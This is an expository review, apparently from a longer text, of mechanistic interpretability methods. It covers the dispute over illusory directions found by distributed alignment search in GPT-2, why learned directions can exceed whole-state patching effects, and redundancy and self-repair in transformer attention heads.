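Better evidence comes from a direction that the team calculated without a search. They computed the gradient, with respect to the residual stream, of the difference between the attention scores that the Name Mover heads give to the two names. Averaged over many prompts, this gradient gives the direction that most efficiently moves the heads' attention from one name to the other. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for a typical pair of random directions in a space of this size. Patching along the gradient gives a decrease of 111.5% and an interchange accuracy of 45.1%. The search used no information about the Name Mover heads, yet it found a direction close to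 the one that most affects their attention. Makelov and colleagues conjecture that the learned direction does better than the gradient because it also affects other heads, such as the backup Name Movers.

They also took the dot product of each component's output with the learned direction to find which components write to it. Only the S-Inhibition heads wrote an amount that depended on the order of the names. So the components that write to the direction and read from it in ordinary runs are known, and both match the circuit that Wang and colleagues had already found by other means. On ordinary web text, the direction was active at words that precede a repeated name. The team picked those passages for their extreme values, so the passages illustrate the direction's role outside the task but don't measure how consistent that role is.

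### Why the residual stream is a bottleneck

Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in bottlenecks such as the residual stream. At the last token position, this running sum is the only way for later layers to receive what earlier layers wrote there, so a signal from the S-Inhibition heads to the Name Movers' queries has to pass through the state that the researcher patches.

The residual stream carries the signal past the MLP layer, so the layer isn't a bottleneck. A patch in the layer can therefore open a second route alongside the one the model uses.

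A signal could still avoid the patch by travelling through other token positions, since attention heads read those too. Wu and colleagues tested this by learning one direction across the 16 earlier positions at layer 7. Its interchange accuracy was only 3%, so at least no single direction at those positions carries the signal.

In the ICLR version, Makelov and colleagues go further and write that the bottleneck prevents directions in this place from affecting the output while lying dormant. That seems too strong, because the bottleneck guarantees only that the position signal is somewhere in the state. A search could still find a mixture of a direction that later layers hardly read and another that hardly varies. The evidence against such a mixture comes from the row-space patch, the gradient and the S-Inhibition heads.

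Oddly, patching the learned direction has a larger effect than patching the whole state, 140.7% against 123.6%. The whole-state patch also copies the value along that direction, so differences in the rest of the state must partly offset its effect. Patching the MLP direction also has a larger effect than patching its whole layer. Without further tests, a larger effect than the whole patch therefore can't distinguish the direction the model uses from the one it doesn't.

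Even the whole-state patch produces the wrong name in only 54.8% of cases. A likely reason is that John is the repeated name in both prompts, so the weaker part of the S-Inhibition signal, which identifies the name itself, still steers the Name Movers away from John after the patch.

### Larger subspaces and random weights

The MLP layer might store name position across many dimensions, in which case a single direction would be a poor test of it. Makelov and colleagues therefore repeated both searches with 100-dimensional subspaces. The decrease grew to 62% in the MLP layer, with an interchange accuracy of 13%, and to 190% in the residual stream, with an interchange accuracy of 89%.

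They then split each of the 100 basis vectors into its null-space and row-space parts and patched the 200-dimensional subspace that the parts span. This larger subspace contains the original one, so a patch that copies a signal the model uses should lose little of its effect. A patch that depends on mixtures should mostly fail, because the two parts of each mixture are now separate directions. In the MLP, the decrease shrank from 62% to 17% and the interchange accuracy fell from 13% to 2%. In the residual stream, the results barely changed, at 200% and 86%. This is probably their cleanest test, because it removes nothing from the subspace and so avoids the dispute about rescaling a shortened vector.

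As a control, the team built a substitute layer with random weights and biases and scaled its outputs to match the size of the real layer 8 MLP's outputs. They kept the real layer in place, because replacing it with a random one might have ruined the model's text. They then trained a direction on the substitute's neurons. For each patch, they added only the resulting change in the substitute's output to the real layer's output. Patching along this direction reduced the logit difference more than patching along the direction found in the trained layer.

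The substitute can produce this result because it sits between the heads that write the position signal and the heads that read it. An effect of 46.7% in the trained layer is therefore not evidence that the layer has learned anything about the task.

### Changing facts in GPT-2 XL

Makelov and colleagues found a stronger version of the same pattern in factual recall. They used GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, and took facts it could recall from CounterFact, a dataset of short factual prompts. They paired facts that shared a relation, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, which gave them 40 pairs across eight relations.

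For each pair, they copied MLP activations from the last token of one subject to the last token of the other, because earlier work had shown the model retrieves the fact there. They trained a direction to make the model give the second fact's answer to the first prompt, for example by placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They repeated this at layers throughout the model.

Patching along the learned directions very often changed the answer, but patching only the row-space part of a direction, or the whole MLP layer, had almost no effect. The difference between the two subjects' activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the null-space part of the learned direction. Since the two parts are perpendicular, its similarity with the row-space part can be at most about 0.4.

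A successful patch does not show that the layer stores the landmark's location. The same mechanism may explain why editing a layer's weights can change a fact even when the layer doesn't seem to store it.

### Does an accuracy of 4% mean the search failed?

The two sides broadly agree on the measurements in the name task. Wu and colleagues repeated the search with 200 training pairs and reached interchange accuracies of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original 74.8% and 4.2%. They too found the signal mainly in layer 8. Interchange accuracy was 11% for a direction in the stream entering that layer, 48% for one in the output of its attention heads, and 69% for one in the stream leaving it.

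They disagree about what the 4% means. Wu and colleagues read it as a failure to find any relevant structure, because the model gets 91.6% of the prompts right and their own work on Alpaca reached about 85%. If they are right, a researcher who checked the accuracy would have discarded the direction and would not have been misled.

Here Makelov and colleagues rely on their defence of the continuous measure, which is that several components share one signal. In this task, four heads write the position signal and three do most of the reading.

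The reply's own results support them on this point. When Wu and colleagues searched each attention head of layer 8 separately, every head scored 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as sources of the position signal. Together, those two heads still scored below 20%. Low accuracy shows only that a direction can't change the answer on its own. The MLP's 4% therefore doesn't show that it contains no relevant structure, since heads that do carry the signal scored 0%.

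Wu and colleagues also infer from their scores that the MLP activations contain hardly any information about name position. That can't be right as stated, because the activations separate the two name orders along the null-space part, although the layer doesn't pass this information on. Both sides agree that the model doesn't rely on this layer for name position, but they disagree about whether anyone would have concluded from the learned direction that it does. Someone who used accuracy alone would not have drawn that conclusion.

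### When the logits move but the answer doesn't

Wu and colleagues object to the fractional measure itself. Suppose a model divides all its probability between two names, and a patch lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. The logit difference has halved, so the patch scores about 50%, although the probabilities have barely changed.

The arithmetic is correct and is a good reason not to report the measure alone, but it doesn't describe this experiment. The model starts with an average logit difference of 3.3, and halving that preference substantially changes the odds.

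Makelov and colleagues define the score for each prompt and then average the scores, so a few prompts with logit differences near zero could also have extreme scores that distort the average. The average logit differences before and after each patch would show whether this matters.

The factual recall experiment avoids the objection altogether, because it counts changed answers.

### Correlated activations

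Wu and colleagues also object to the comparison of activations along the two parts of the MLP direction. They argue that a difference in how well the two parts separate the prompts can't support a strong causal claim, because activations can track a concept closely without affecting the output.

This objection would be a serious problem if the plots of activations were the only evidence, but the causal evidence comes from the patches, which show an effect of 46.7% for the full direction and 13.5% for the part outside the null space. The plots help explain that drop by showing where the variation lies. The objection also matches what Makelov and colleagues say is happening in the layer, which is that the null-space part varies with name position and has no effect on the output.

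### Directions trained on one pair of facts

The objection to the factual recall experiment is harder to answer. Wu and colleagues point out that each direction was fitted to a single pair of facts and then tested on that same pair. Such a search matches the network to a trivial algorithm that always returns the source prompt's answer. They expect that many directions can produce that answer, but that none would work on other pairs or help much in explaining how the model recalls facts.

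The cosine similarity of 0.9 makes this more plausible, because it means that the null-space part of each direction lies close to the difference between two particular activations, as we would expect if the search had fitted that pair. There is no test on other facts that provides evidence against this explanation.

Makelov and colleagues tested for overfitting in the name task by training directions in every layer on prompts with only two names and one template. The directions did overfit, scoring much higher on their training prompts than on the full test set. The researchers had suspected that so little data would let the search succeed in any layer, but the effect stayed small in layers far from the position signal. This is reassuring about the name task, where the main experiments used much more varied data. It doesn't settle what happens with one pair of facts in a larger model.

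The MLP direction for name position works on unseen names and a new template but rarely changes the answer, while the directions for facts often change the answer, but only for the pair that produced them. Neither experiment produced a direction that works on new prompts, often changes the answer, and depends on a dormant pathway. Such a direction would be much more likely to mislead a careful researcher. The closest case is the 100-dimensional MLP subspace, which has an interchange accuracy of 13% on held-out prompts.

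Both models are also small and date from 2019. The experiments show that the mechanism occurs in trained transformers, but we can't infer from them how often a search in a current model would encounter it.

### What changed in the ICLR version

Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the ICLR version. He had already helped write parts of the 2023 text, and its acknowledgements mention his pushback on its framing. The two versions report identical results for the name task.

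The ICLR version is shorter and refers readers to the 2023 text as the full version. It leaves out the 100-dimensional subspaces and the overfitting test with two names, both of which bear on the dispute. The two versions report identical percentages for interchange accuracy but define it differently. In the 2023 text, the model has to predict the wrong name, whereas in the ICLR version the wrong name only has to score higher than the right one, even if a third word scores higher than both. The caption of the results table also wrongly describes higher values of the fractional measure as less successful patches, while the main text describes them correctly.

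The most significant change is in how Makelov and colleagues describe the danger. They now contrast the fabricated variable with one that the model uses "in a wide range of contexts", and they write that the effect seems strongest when a search overfits a small dataset. This is closer to the position of Wu and colleagues, whether or not the reply prompted it. But the ICLR version still includes the factual recall experiment, which trains each direction on a single pair.

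## When part of a state does more than the whole

In GPT-2 Small, patching the learned direction in the residual stream moved the output further than patching the whole state that contains it. Published scores show the same pattern on a larger scale. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, ranks methods for finding directions by how far a patch shifts the log odds between two continuations. Distributed alignment search (DAS) ranks highest, with a median score two to three times that of copying the whole state. Tigges and colleagues (2024) learned a single direction for sentiment that scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole state scores 100%.

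If these scores measured how much information a network sends through a direction, part of the state would carry more information than the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) argues that most of the excess comes from the objective used to train the direction, because that objective rewards a larger effect than the network itself produces.

### What copying the whole state measures

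The argument concerns pairs of prompts, a base and a source, that have different correct next words. The output measure is the logit difference, meaning the logit of the source prompt's answer minus that of the base prompt's answer. T is the change in this difference when the source prompt replaces the base prompt, and G is the change when a patch copies the whole state at one site from the source run into the base run.

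G equals T exactly at two kinds of site. One is a full layer, patched at every token position at once, and the other is the readout, which is the residual stream after the last layer at the last token position. At both, every difference between the two runs reaches the output through the copied state, so the patched run produces the source run's output. If a learned direction scores above T at one of these sites, it has a larger effect than copying the whole state.

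At a single position in a middle layer, G is usually smaller than T but can be larger, because the later layers also take input from the other positions. In the open model Pythia-410m, copying the whole state at the two sentiment words of a review produced up to 121.7% of T.

### Why the effects of the parts add up

Let Δ be the source run's state minus the base run's state, and let w be the gradient of the output measure, which gives the rate at which the output rises as each coordinate of the state increases. To first order, moving the state by any vector changes the output by the dot product of w with that vector. A patch along a unit vector d moves the state by (d·Δ)d, so

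effect of patching d = (w·d)(d·Δ)

The same kind of product determined the output of the three-unit network.

The state change Δ is the sum of its components along any complete set of perpendicular directions, so the effects of patching each direction add up to w·Δ, the effect of patching the whole state. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number, which means that the rest of the state change pushes the output back. A higher score therefore doesn't mean that the direction isolates the concept more cleanly.

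Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. The input changes only the first coordinate, so Δ = (1, 0), but the output depends on both, so w = (1, 1).

| What the patch copies | Movement of the state (rounded) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| the whole state | (1, 0) | 1 |
| the direction of the change, (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| the best direction, (0.924, 0.383) | (0.854, 0.354) | 1.207 |
| the direction perpendicular to it | (0.146, −0.354) | −0.207 |

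The best direction has a larger effect than the whole state because it moves the second coordinate by 0.354, even though that coordinate has the same value in both runs. The perpendicular direction has a negative effect only because it moves the second coordinate back; no separate feature works against the answer.

If we change the gradient to w = (0, 1), the output no longer depends on the coordinate that the input changes. Patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along the direction halfway between the two coordinates has an effect of ½. This is the dormant-pathway case, where the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is dormant. The ordinary excess and the dormant-pathway illusion therefore have the same geometry, with different angles between w and Δ.

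### How far one direction can go

What a patch copies is perpendicular to what it leaves behind. By Thales' theorem, every state that a researcher can reach by patching one direction therefore lies on a sphere whose diameter runs from the base state to the source state. To first order, the output rises steadily in the direction of w, so the largest effect is at the point of the sphere that lies furthest that way. The sphere's centre is half of Δ away from the base state and its radius is half the length of Δ, which gives

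largest effect = ½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

This equals w·Δ only if w and Δ point the same way. If the angle between them is θ, and θ is less than 90 degrees, then

largest effect ÷ effect of the whole state = ½(1 + 1/cos θ)

The ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees, about 3.4 at 80 degrees and about 6.2 at 85 degrees. The direction with the largest effect lies halfway between w and Δ. Patching along either w or Δ has exactly the same effect as patching the whole state.

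The same direction is normally used for many prompt pairs. Its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ over the pairs. This effect can take any value between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M, while the average effect of the whole state is the sum of the eigenvalues. When the gradients of all pairs lie along one line, the formula with the angle still applies, with Δ replaced by an average change.

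A patch can also depend on a dormant pathway without any excess, as the disputed direction in the three-unit network does.

### What the training objective selects

DAS usually minimises cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the wanted answer. This loss reaches zero only when the patched model gives that answer probability 1, which even the source run rarely does. Gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the patch's effect beyond that of patching the whole state, moving the learned direction towards the one halfway between w and Δ. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such objectives effect-seeking.

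A target-aimed objective is lowest when the effect has a chosen size. One example is the squared difference between the patch's effect on a pair and that pair's T. Other methods choose a direction without using the effect. For instance, a difference of means subtracts the average state for one class of prompts from the average for the other.

Bao and colleagues (2026) had already proposed changing the objective, arguing that maximising a probability makes steering prone to overfitting. Their method, CDAS, keeps the DAS patch but trains the patched run to match the source run's probabilities for every possible next word. It measures the mismatch with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Making the patched run more certain than the source run no longer improves the score.

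However, reaching the target doesn't identify the direction that the network uses. In the two-dimensional example with w = (1, 1), patching along (1, 0) has an effect of 1. Patching along (1, 1)/√2 has the same effect, even though it moves the second coordinate by ½ and the input never changes that coordinate. An objective that targets an effect of 1 scores both directions equally. It removes the inflated score, but a researcher still needs other evidence that the network uses the chosen direction.

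### Measurements just before the output

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested the theory on 90 tasks covering grammar, sentiment, facts and indirect object identification. They used fourteen models of 124 million to 32 billion parameters, from six families including GPT-2, Llama and Qwen. They began at the readout, where copying the whole state gives exactly T.

The main analysis covers 1,168 combinations of model and task. In 1,124 of these, a search for the largest effect found a single direction whose effect was significantly above T. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded T in 1,096 of the 1,124, with a median effect between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. From the same random starting directions, DAS with squared error ended a median of 3.0% away from T. The CDAS objective gave medians between 0.91 and 1.06 times T, although individual results ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times T. Only the objective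 differed between these runs, so the results are strong evidence that it produces most of the excess.

The theory also predicted how large the excess could be. In tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle between the gradient and the average state change was 79.7 degrees. At that angle, the formula allows a maximum effect of about 3.3 times T. An angle computed before any training predicted the largest effect with a median error of 2.1 to 5.6% in every model except Gemma-2-9B, which squashes its final logits into a fixed range. In that model, the largest effect on the test pairs exceeded the first-order prediction in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none after the researchers removed the squashing.

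Another possible explanation is that a second feature changes along with the concept and works against the answer, so copying the whole state copies that opposing feature too. This could happen in *CausalGym*'s agreement tasks, where the subject's noun changes together with its number, as in "senators" and "minister". Tanyel and Ayvaz built new pairs that change only the number. DAS reached medians of 1.20 to 2.14 times T on these, compared with 1.17 to 2.09 on the original pairs. Changing only the noun moved the output by 0.00 T on average. The noun therefore doesn't explain the excess, though some feature of the plural form itself could still work against the answer.

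Testing on new prompts doesn't remove the excess either. On unseen prompts from the RAVEL benchmark, DAS exceeded T in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could. A push common to all the prompts generalises as well as a real signal does. The excess was much less robust when the test prompts used a different grammatical construction or review template. The median effect of DAS was 0.45 times T in one such test and 0.83 times T in another, mostly because no single direction exceeded T any more.

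Larger models had a larger excess. From the smallest to the largest of three sizes in the Pythia, Qwen and Llama families, the effect of DAS relative to T rose by a median of 16 to 29%, depending on the task. The increase was uneven, with almost none in Qwen and Llama on RAVEL.

### Tasks where a single direction falls short

Training a direction to have a large effect doesn't always produce one larger than T, the effect of the whole state. With twenty names in the indirect object identification prompts, even the best single direction had a smaller effect than T in every model. DAS with cross-entropy reached only 0.15 to 0.23 times T.

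For example, suppose one prompt pair has w = Δ = (1, 0) and another has w = Δ = (0, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1 on each pair. Copying only along a unit direction (d₁, d₂) has an effect of d₁² on the first and d₂² on the second. These add up to 1, so the average is always ½. The test set with twenty names has 43 or 44 different pairs of answers, so one direction would have to work for many different gradients. By contrast, a single direction can carry the two-valued position signal in the middle of GPT-2 Small.

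The excess returned when the researchers allowed more directions. With a 16-dimensional subspace, the effect of DAS was between 1.13 and 1.60 times T in every model. In the other tasks, subspaces of 2 to 64 dimensions gave nearly the same results as a single direction. The researchers also copied everything except one learned direction. This had a significantly larger effect than copying everything in 1,129 of the 1,149 cases where an excess was possible. Leaving out a single direction among hundreds or thousands can therefore inflate the effect.

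Cross-entropy also fell short in some tasks with words such as "ever", which need a licensing word like "no" earlier in the sentence. These tasks account for 27 of the 28 cases in which DAS failed to exceed T although some direction could. The answer to every base prompt was "ever", but the models gave that word a probability of only 0.003 to 0.006. The largest shifts in log odds come mainly from making "ever" even less likely. This barely reduces cross-entropy, because its derivative with respect to a wrong word's logit is that word's probability.

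### Sites where the whole state has little effect

In the middle of a network, the effect of copying part of a state should be compared with G, the effect of copying the whole state at the same site. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured G in six models of up to a billion parameters. Each site was the last token of one region of the sentence, such as the subject, in one layer, and they tested every second layer. Changing the input changed the state at 18,221 sites. At 16,489 of these, DAS with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state.

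A site might seem unimportant only because its effect depends on another part of the sentence, so they also measured how much each site added when they copied one other region of the same layer at the same time, and used that figure if it was larger. DAS still exceeded this reference at 15,998 sites. At 4,630 sites, the whole state had no significant positive effect by this measure, but DAS had one at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times T and nine in ten below 0.43 times T.

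One prompt is a movie review that calls a film "sweet", says that the reviewer "cherished" it and asks for a conclusion. Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moves the answer by about 0.1 T, while copying only the DAS direction moves it by 0.86 T. Freezing the attention patterns of the later layers at their base-run values reduces the DAS effect to 0.09 T, so almost all of the excess depended on the patch changing where later heads attend.

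A head's attention to a position depends on a score. If a is the gradient of that score with respect to the state at the position, and Δ is the difference in that state between the runs, then copying the whole state changes the score by about a·Δ, while patching the best single direction changes it by about ½(a·Δ + |a||Δ|). The patch can therefore raise the score even when a·Δ is zero and copying the whole state has almost no effect on it. The softmax that turns scores into attention weights can then make attention rise sharply. A position with 1% of a head's attention gets 50% once its score rises by about 4.6, if the other scores stay the same.

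Across all the sites, freezing attention removed 58% of the excess over the whole state. It removed 75% of the total effect of DAS at the 4,300 sites above, but only 10% of the total effect of copying whole states. The share was much larger in tasks on words such as "ever" than in tasks on subject-verb agreement. The attention formula doesn't predict the pattern well. It describes only the first layer that reads the patched state, and in the movie review attention rises later. Across sites, the formula predicted the share of the effect that depended on attention no better than simple measures such as the size of the state change.

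Changing the target has a different result here than at the readout. A squared error with target T still gave a median effect 0.09 T above that of the whole state, because a single site usually carries only part of T. It also produced effects at 4,354 of the 4,630 sites where the whole state had none, compared with 3,720 for CDAS. Both objectives reward reproducing the source run's answer from one site, whether or not the network sends the answer through that site.

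When Tanyel and Ayvaz used each site's own G as the target for the squared error, the learned effects stayed close to G. This supports their account of the excess, but training toward G partly guarantees this agreement. A comparison without any training is more informative. Outside indirect object identification, the difference of means had 0.88 times the total effect of the whole state, the average gradient had 0.93 times, and the direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. Choosing the halfway direction is therefore enough to create an excess without training.

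### The benchmark and the sentiment direction again

Part of DAS's lead on *CausalGym* comes from a coding error. The benchmark's released code swaps the token positions of the base and source sentences, which affects 19 of the 29 tasks. Tanyel and Ayvaz corrected the code and reran those tasks on five small Pythia models. The difference-of-means method's score rose from 58–78% of the whole state's score to 96–98%. DAS still scored 1.9 to 3.7 times as high as the whole state and beat every other method on all 19 tasks.

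The excess is therefore real, but it doesn't make DAS the best method for locating a concept. *CausalGym* checks this with control tasks that have arbitrary labels. With the control scores subtracted, DAS did better than the whole state on the median task in only the two smallest of nine models.

Comparing DAS with whole-state copying changes the map of one task in Pythia-1b. The task depends on whether a sentence begins with "No" or "The", and *CausalGym* used DAS to trace the signal from that word to "that", then to the auxiliary verb and then to the main verb. Copying whole states confirms this path. But from layer 6 to layer 8, the strongest DAS effect is still at the first word, where it reaches 1.1 to 1.4 times T. Copying the whole state there gives at most 0.06 T, so the signal has already moved to a later word.

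The published sentiment result of 109.8% is much weaker evidence of an effect above 100%, and could be noise from a small test set. Tanyel and Ayvaz reran the original code on the same model, Pythia-1.4b, and got 114.7%, with a 95% interval from 85.0% to 137.4%. Across seven models, the interval included 100% in six and was entirely below it in one.

Other benchmarks measure accuracy, which can't show whether part of a state has a larger effect than the whole once patching the whole state gets every prompt right. Part of a state can also score higher than the whole for a good reason. On RAVEL, Huang and colleagues average how often a patch changes the chosen attribute and how often it leaves the others unchanged. Copying everything about Tokyo into a prompt about Paris should change the language as well as the continent, so a direction that changes only the continent should score higher.

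### Maps that can learn the task

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if DAS can use any invertible function instead of a rotation. The function turns the state into new variables, the researcher swaps some of them between runs, and the inverse turns the result back into a state.

They prove that such a function can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, given a few assumptions, mainly that every layer keeps different inputs distinct and has some state that leads to each possible output. The function can then identify the inputs from their states, compute the algorithm's output and supply a state that produces it. The network doesn't need to compute any of the algorithm's intermediate steps.

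This proves only that a suitable function exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting. So they also trained flexible functions, using reversible neural networks, and tested them on new data. On indirect object identification, the trained functions reached 100% accuracy in Pythia models with random weights. They also worked well in fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, which begins to learn the task around training step 3,000, the most flexible function gave nearly perfect accuracy at every stage of training.

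With rotations, by contrast, accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance and came close to 100% only in the fully trained model. That is a good reason to keep the restriction to linear maps, but the restriction creates the dilemma in the paper's title. A rotation can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, while a function flexible enough to find it may perform the task itself.

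The restriction doesn't prevent the excess, since a single direction is enough to produce it. Tanyel and Ayvaz also quote Sutter and colleagues' observation that a linear map can be more accurate than the network itself, perhaps because the map learns part of the task.

### Choosing the whole state as the reference

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of the whole state alongside every learned effect. This seems a sensible default, because copying a whole state involves no training and shows what the difference between two inputs does through that site. But the whole state is still a chosen reference, and someone who thinks the three-unit network contains two real effects that cancel can say that copying the whole state hides them. Tanyel and Ayvaz accept that their comparison doesn't settle whether the hidden effect is an illusion.

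The theory is also less reliable in the middle of a network than at the readout. It is a first-order approximation, and at 4,894 of the 18,221 sites DAS had a larger effect than the approximation allows, mostly through attention. The direct comparison with the whole state doesn't depend on the approximation, but inside the network it covers only single directions, and in the four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters it covers only three grammatical tasks. All the models were base models, without the later training that turns them into assistants. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked their theorems with Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but no independent group seems to have repeated the measurements.

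Finally, the network may use a site even if copying its whole state has little effect. The stronger reference copies only one other region of the sentence at a time along with the site. If three regions carry the same information and any one of them is enough, copying one or two may change nothing, although the network uses all three.

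## Redundant components and self-repair

Static redundancy means that several regions of a sentence already carry the same information before the researcher intervenes. In self-repair, a later part of the network changes its behavior after the ablation and makes up for some of the loss. A researcher who ablates one part at a time will underestimate that part's importance in either case, but the experiment that detects self-repair can miss static redundancy entirely.

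### A backup and a duplicate

Suppose a network takes in a number x and has a main unit m = x and a backup unit b = max(0, x − m). Its output is m + b. With x = 1, m is 1 and b is 0, so m produces the whole output of 1. If a researcher sets m to 0, b rises to 1 and the output is still 1. But if the researcher also holds b at its normal value of 0, the output falls to 0.

Now suppose both units always carry x, so m = n = x, and the output is the larger of the two. Setting m to 0 again leaves the output at 1. Holding n at its normal value makes no difference, because setting m to 0 doesn't change n.

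| What the researcher does | Output with a backup, m + b | Output with a duplicate, max(m, n) |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 + 0 = 1 | max(1, 1) = 1 |
| sets m to 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | max(0, 1) = 1 |
| sets m to 0, holds the other unit at its normal value | 0 + 0 = 0 | max(0, 1) = 1 |
| sets both units to 0 | 0 + 0 = 0 | max(0, 0) = 0 |

Only removing both units shows that the duplicate network needs either of them.

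Wang and colleagues consider a model that runs two identical circuits and combines their answers with an OR. Either circuit alone reproduces the model's behaviour, so a researcher could find one and miss the other. They therefore check that a proposed circuit and the full model still agree after the same heads are removed from both. For the name task in GPT-2 Small, a search for the worst cases found sets of heads whose removal left the circuit and the model up to 3.09 logits apart, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. Wang and colleagues think training is unlikely to produce perfect duplicates, but that redundancy is more likely when a researcher studies one narrow task. This is plausible because two heads that behave differently on most text may do the same thing on sentences about Mary and John.

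### Total and direct effects

The toy example compares the total and direct effects of an ablation. The total effect is the change in the output when everything after the ablated part recomputes. The direct effect is the change when every other part keeps its normal value, so the ablation affects the output only through the path straight from the ablated part. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) take both definitions from causal inference.

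*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures self-repair as the gap between the drop in the correct next token's logit predicted from a component's direct effect and the actual drop when the component is ablated. Before the last matrix turns the residual stream into logits, LayerNorm divides the stream by a scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length. If S stays at its value from the ordinary run, the logit is the dot product of the stream with a fixed vector w, plus a constant. A component that writes c to the stream therefore has a direct effect of w·c. Because the stream is the sum of what the components write, their direct effects add up to the logit, apart from the constant.

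Let Δlogit be the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation, which is the total effect, and let ΔDE be the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. Then

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit, and ablating it removes that contribution but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If a head supports the right token and self-repair is negative, the ablation has also damaged later parts of the network, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage.

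The formula gives 0 − (−1) = 1 for the backup network and 0 for the duplicate network, because changing m in the duplicate network has no effect even with n held fixed. The measure therefore doesn't detect static redundancy. In a transformer, static redundancy also tends to occur further from the output, since the effects of two heads that both raise the right token's logit add up. A duplicate arises when a later component reads from both heads and responds if either is active.

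The measure also misses any repair of indirect contributions. For example, the S-Inhibition heads in the name task work mostly by changing where the Name Mover heads attend, so their direct effect reflects little of what they do.

### Backup heads in the name task

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by accident. They knocked out all three Name Mover heads to check for copies they might have missed, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. The knockout replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who is who but keeps the grammar.

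They then measured which heads directly affected the output after the knockout and picked the eight with the largest effect. In the intact model, four of these backup heads closely resemble the Name Movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one prefers the first occurrence of the repeated name, and one seems to copy the subject of the clause. So "backup" covers several kinds of behaviour. A head that copies both names equally barely affects the difference between their logits in an ordinary run, much like unit b. A head that already copies the right name is partly a duplicate, and its extra contribution after the knockout is self-repair.

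### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a larger model and on a different task. They used a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla language model and 1,209 factual prompts from CounterFact. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer at the last token with that layer's output on each of 15 other prompts. They then measured how every later layer's direct effect on the model's top answer changed.

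For most prompts and layers, McGrath and colleagues found that ablating a layer did less damage than losing its direct effect alone would cause, even though ablation can also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more than usual, while most other attention layers barely changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads.

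A second compensating mechanism was in the late MLP layers, which often lower the logit of the top answer in ordinary runs. They lowered it less after an attention layer supporting that answer was ablated. Attention layers did most of the compensating after early ablations, while MLP layers did nearly all of it after an ablation at layer 23 of 32. At that layer, the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variation in compensation. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where the two mechanisms together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

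The 70% is an average from removing whole layers in one model on one kind of prompt. It doesn't measure how well a network compensates for losing a single head, which is a smaller component.

### Where backups might come from

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups in GPT-2 came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to work without them. Chinchilla was trained without dropout and still repairs itself. McGrath and colleagues say this disproves the guess, which is right if the guess was that self-repair requires dropout. But dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2.

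It is surprising that a network would use parameters to compensate for ablations, which never happen in normal use. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training sometimes breaks components by accident, which would encourage robustness as dropout does, but they have no evidence for this.

Rushing and Nanda propose a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer reduces the error remaining in the stream's current estimate of the answer. Several heads can do the same job, and the earliest one to do it also removes the signal that triggers the others. If a researcher ablates that head, the signal stays in the stream and a later head responds to it. Rushing and Nanda tested this by giving the backup heads the stream that the Name Movers normally read, and the backups began copying names. The backups also copy names on some ordinary text. These results are good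 evidence that the two groups share a trigger, but weaker evidence that transformers work this way in general. Rushing and Nanda note that other kinds of head, such as those that attend to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

Further training can also change the amount of self-repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment in which self-repair of one Name Mover, head 9.9, grew roughly in line with fine-tuning time on the name task, until an abrupt shift.

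### Single heads on ordinary text

Both earlier studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead used text from The Pile, a large and varied training dataset. They ablated individual heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens for most of the GPT-2 and Pythia models. Because a head contributes little on most tokens, they often analyzed only the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect.

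Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair in every model family. The repair was nearly always partial, so ablating a head still lowered the logit on average, but by less than the head's direct effect.

Self-repair varies widely from token to token around these averages. When the same head was removed, later layers restored almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, where the model did better without the head. Head 14 in layer 20 of Pythia-410M has large direct effects on some tokens, but the size of these effects hardly predicted how much the logit changed when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda conclude that self-repair is unlikely to have one clear mechanism.

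They are not very worried that this will interfere with finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head still stands out when repair hides part of its effect. The risk of missing a head is greater if its importance is borderline, or on narrow tasks where repair is complete or overcompensates. Repair was nearly complete for the Name Movers.

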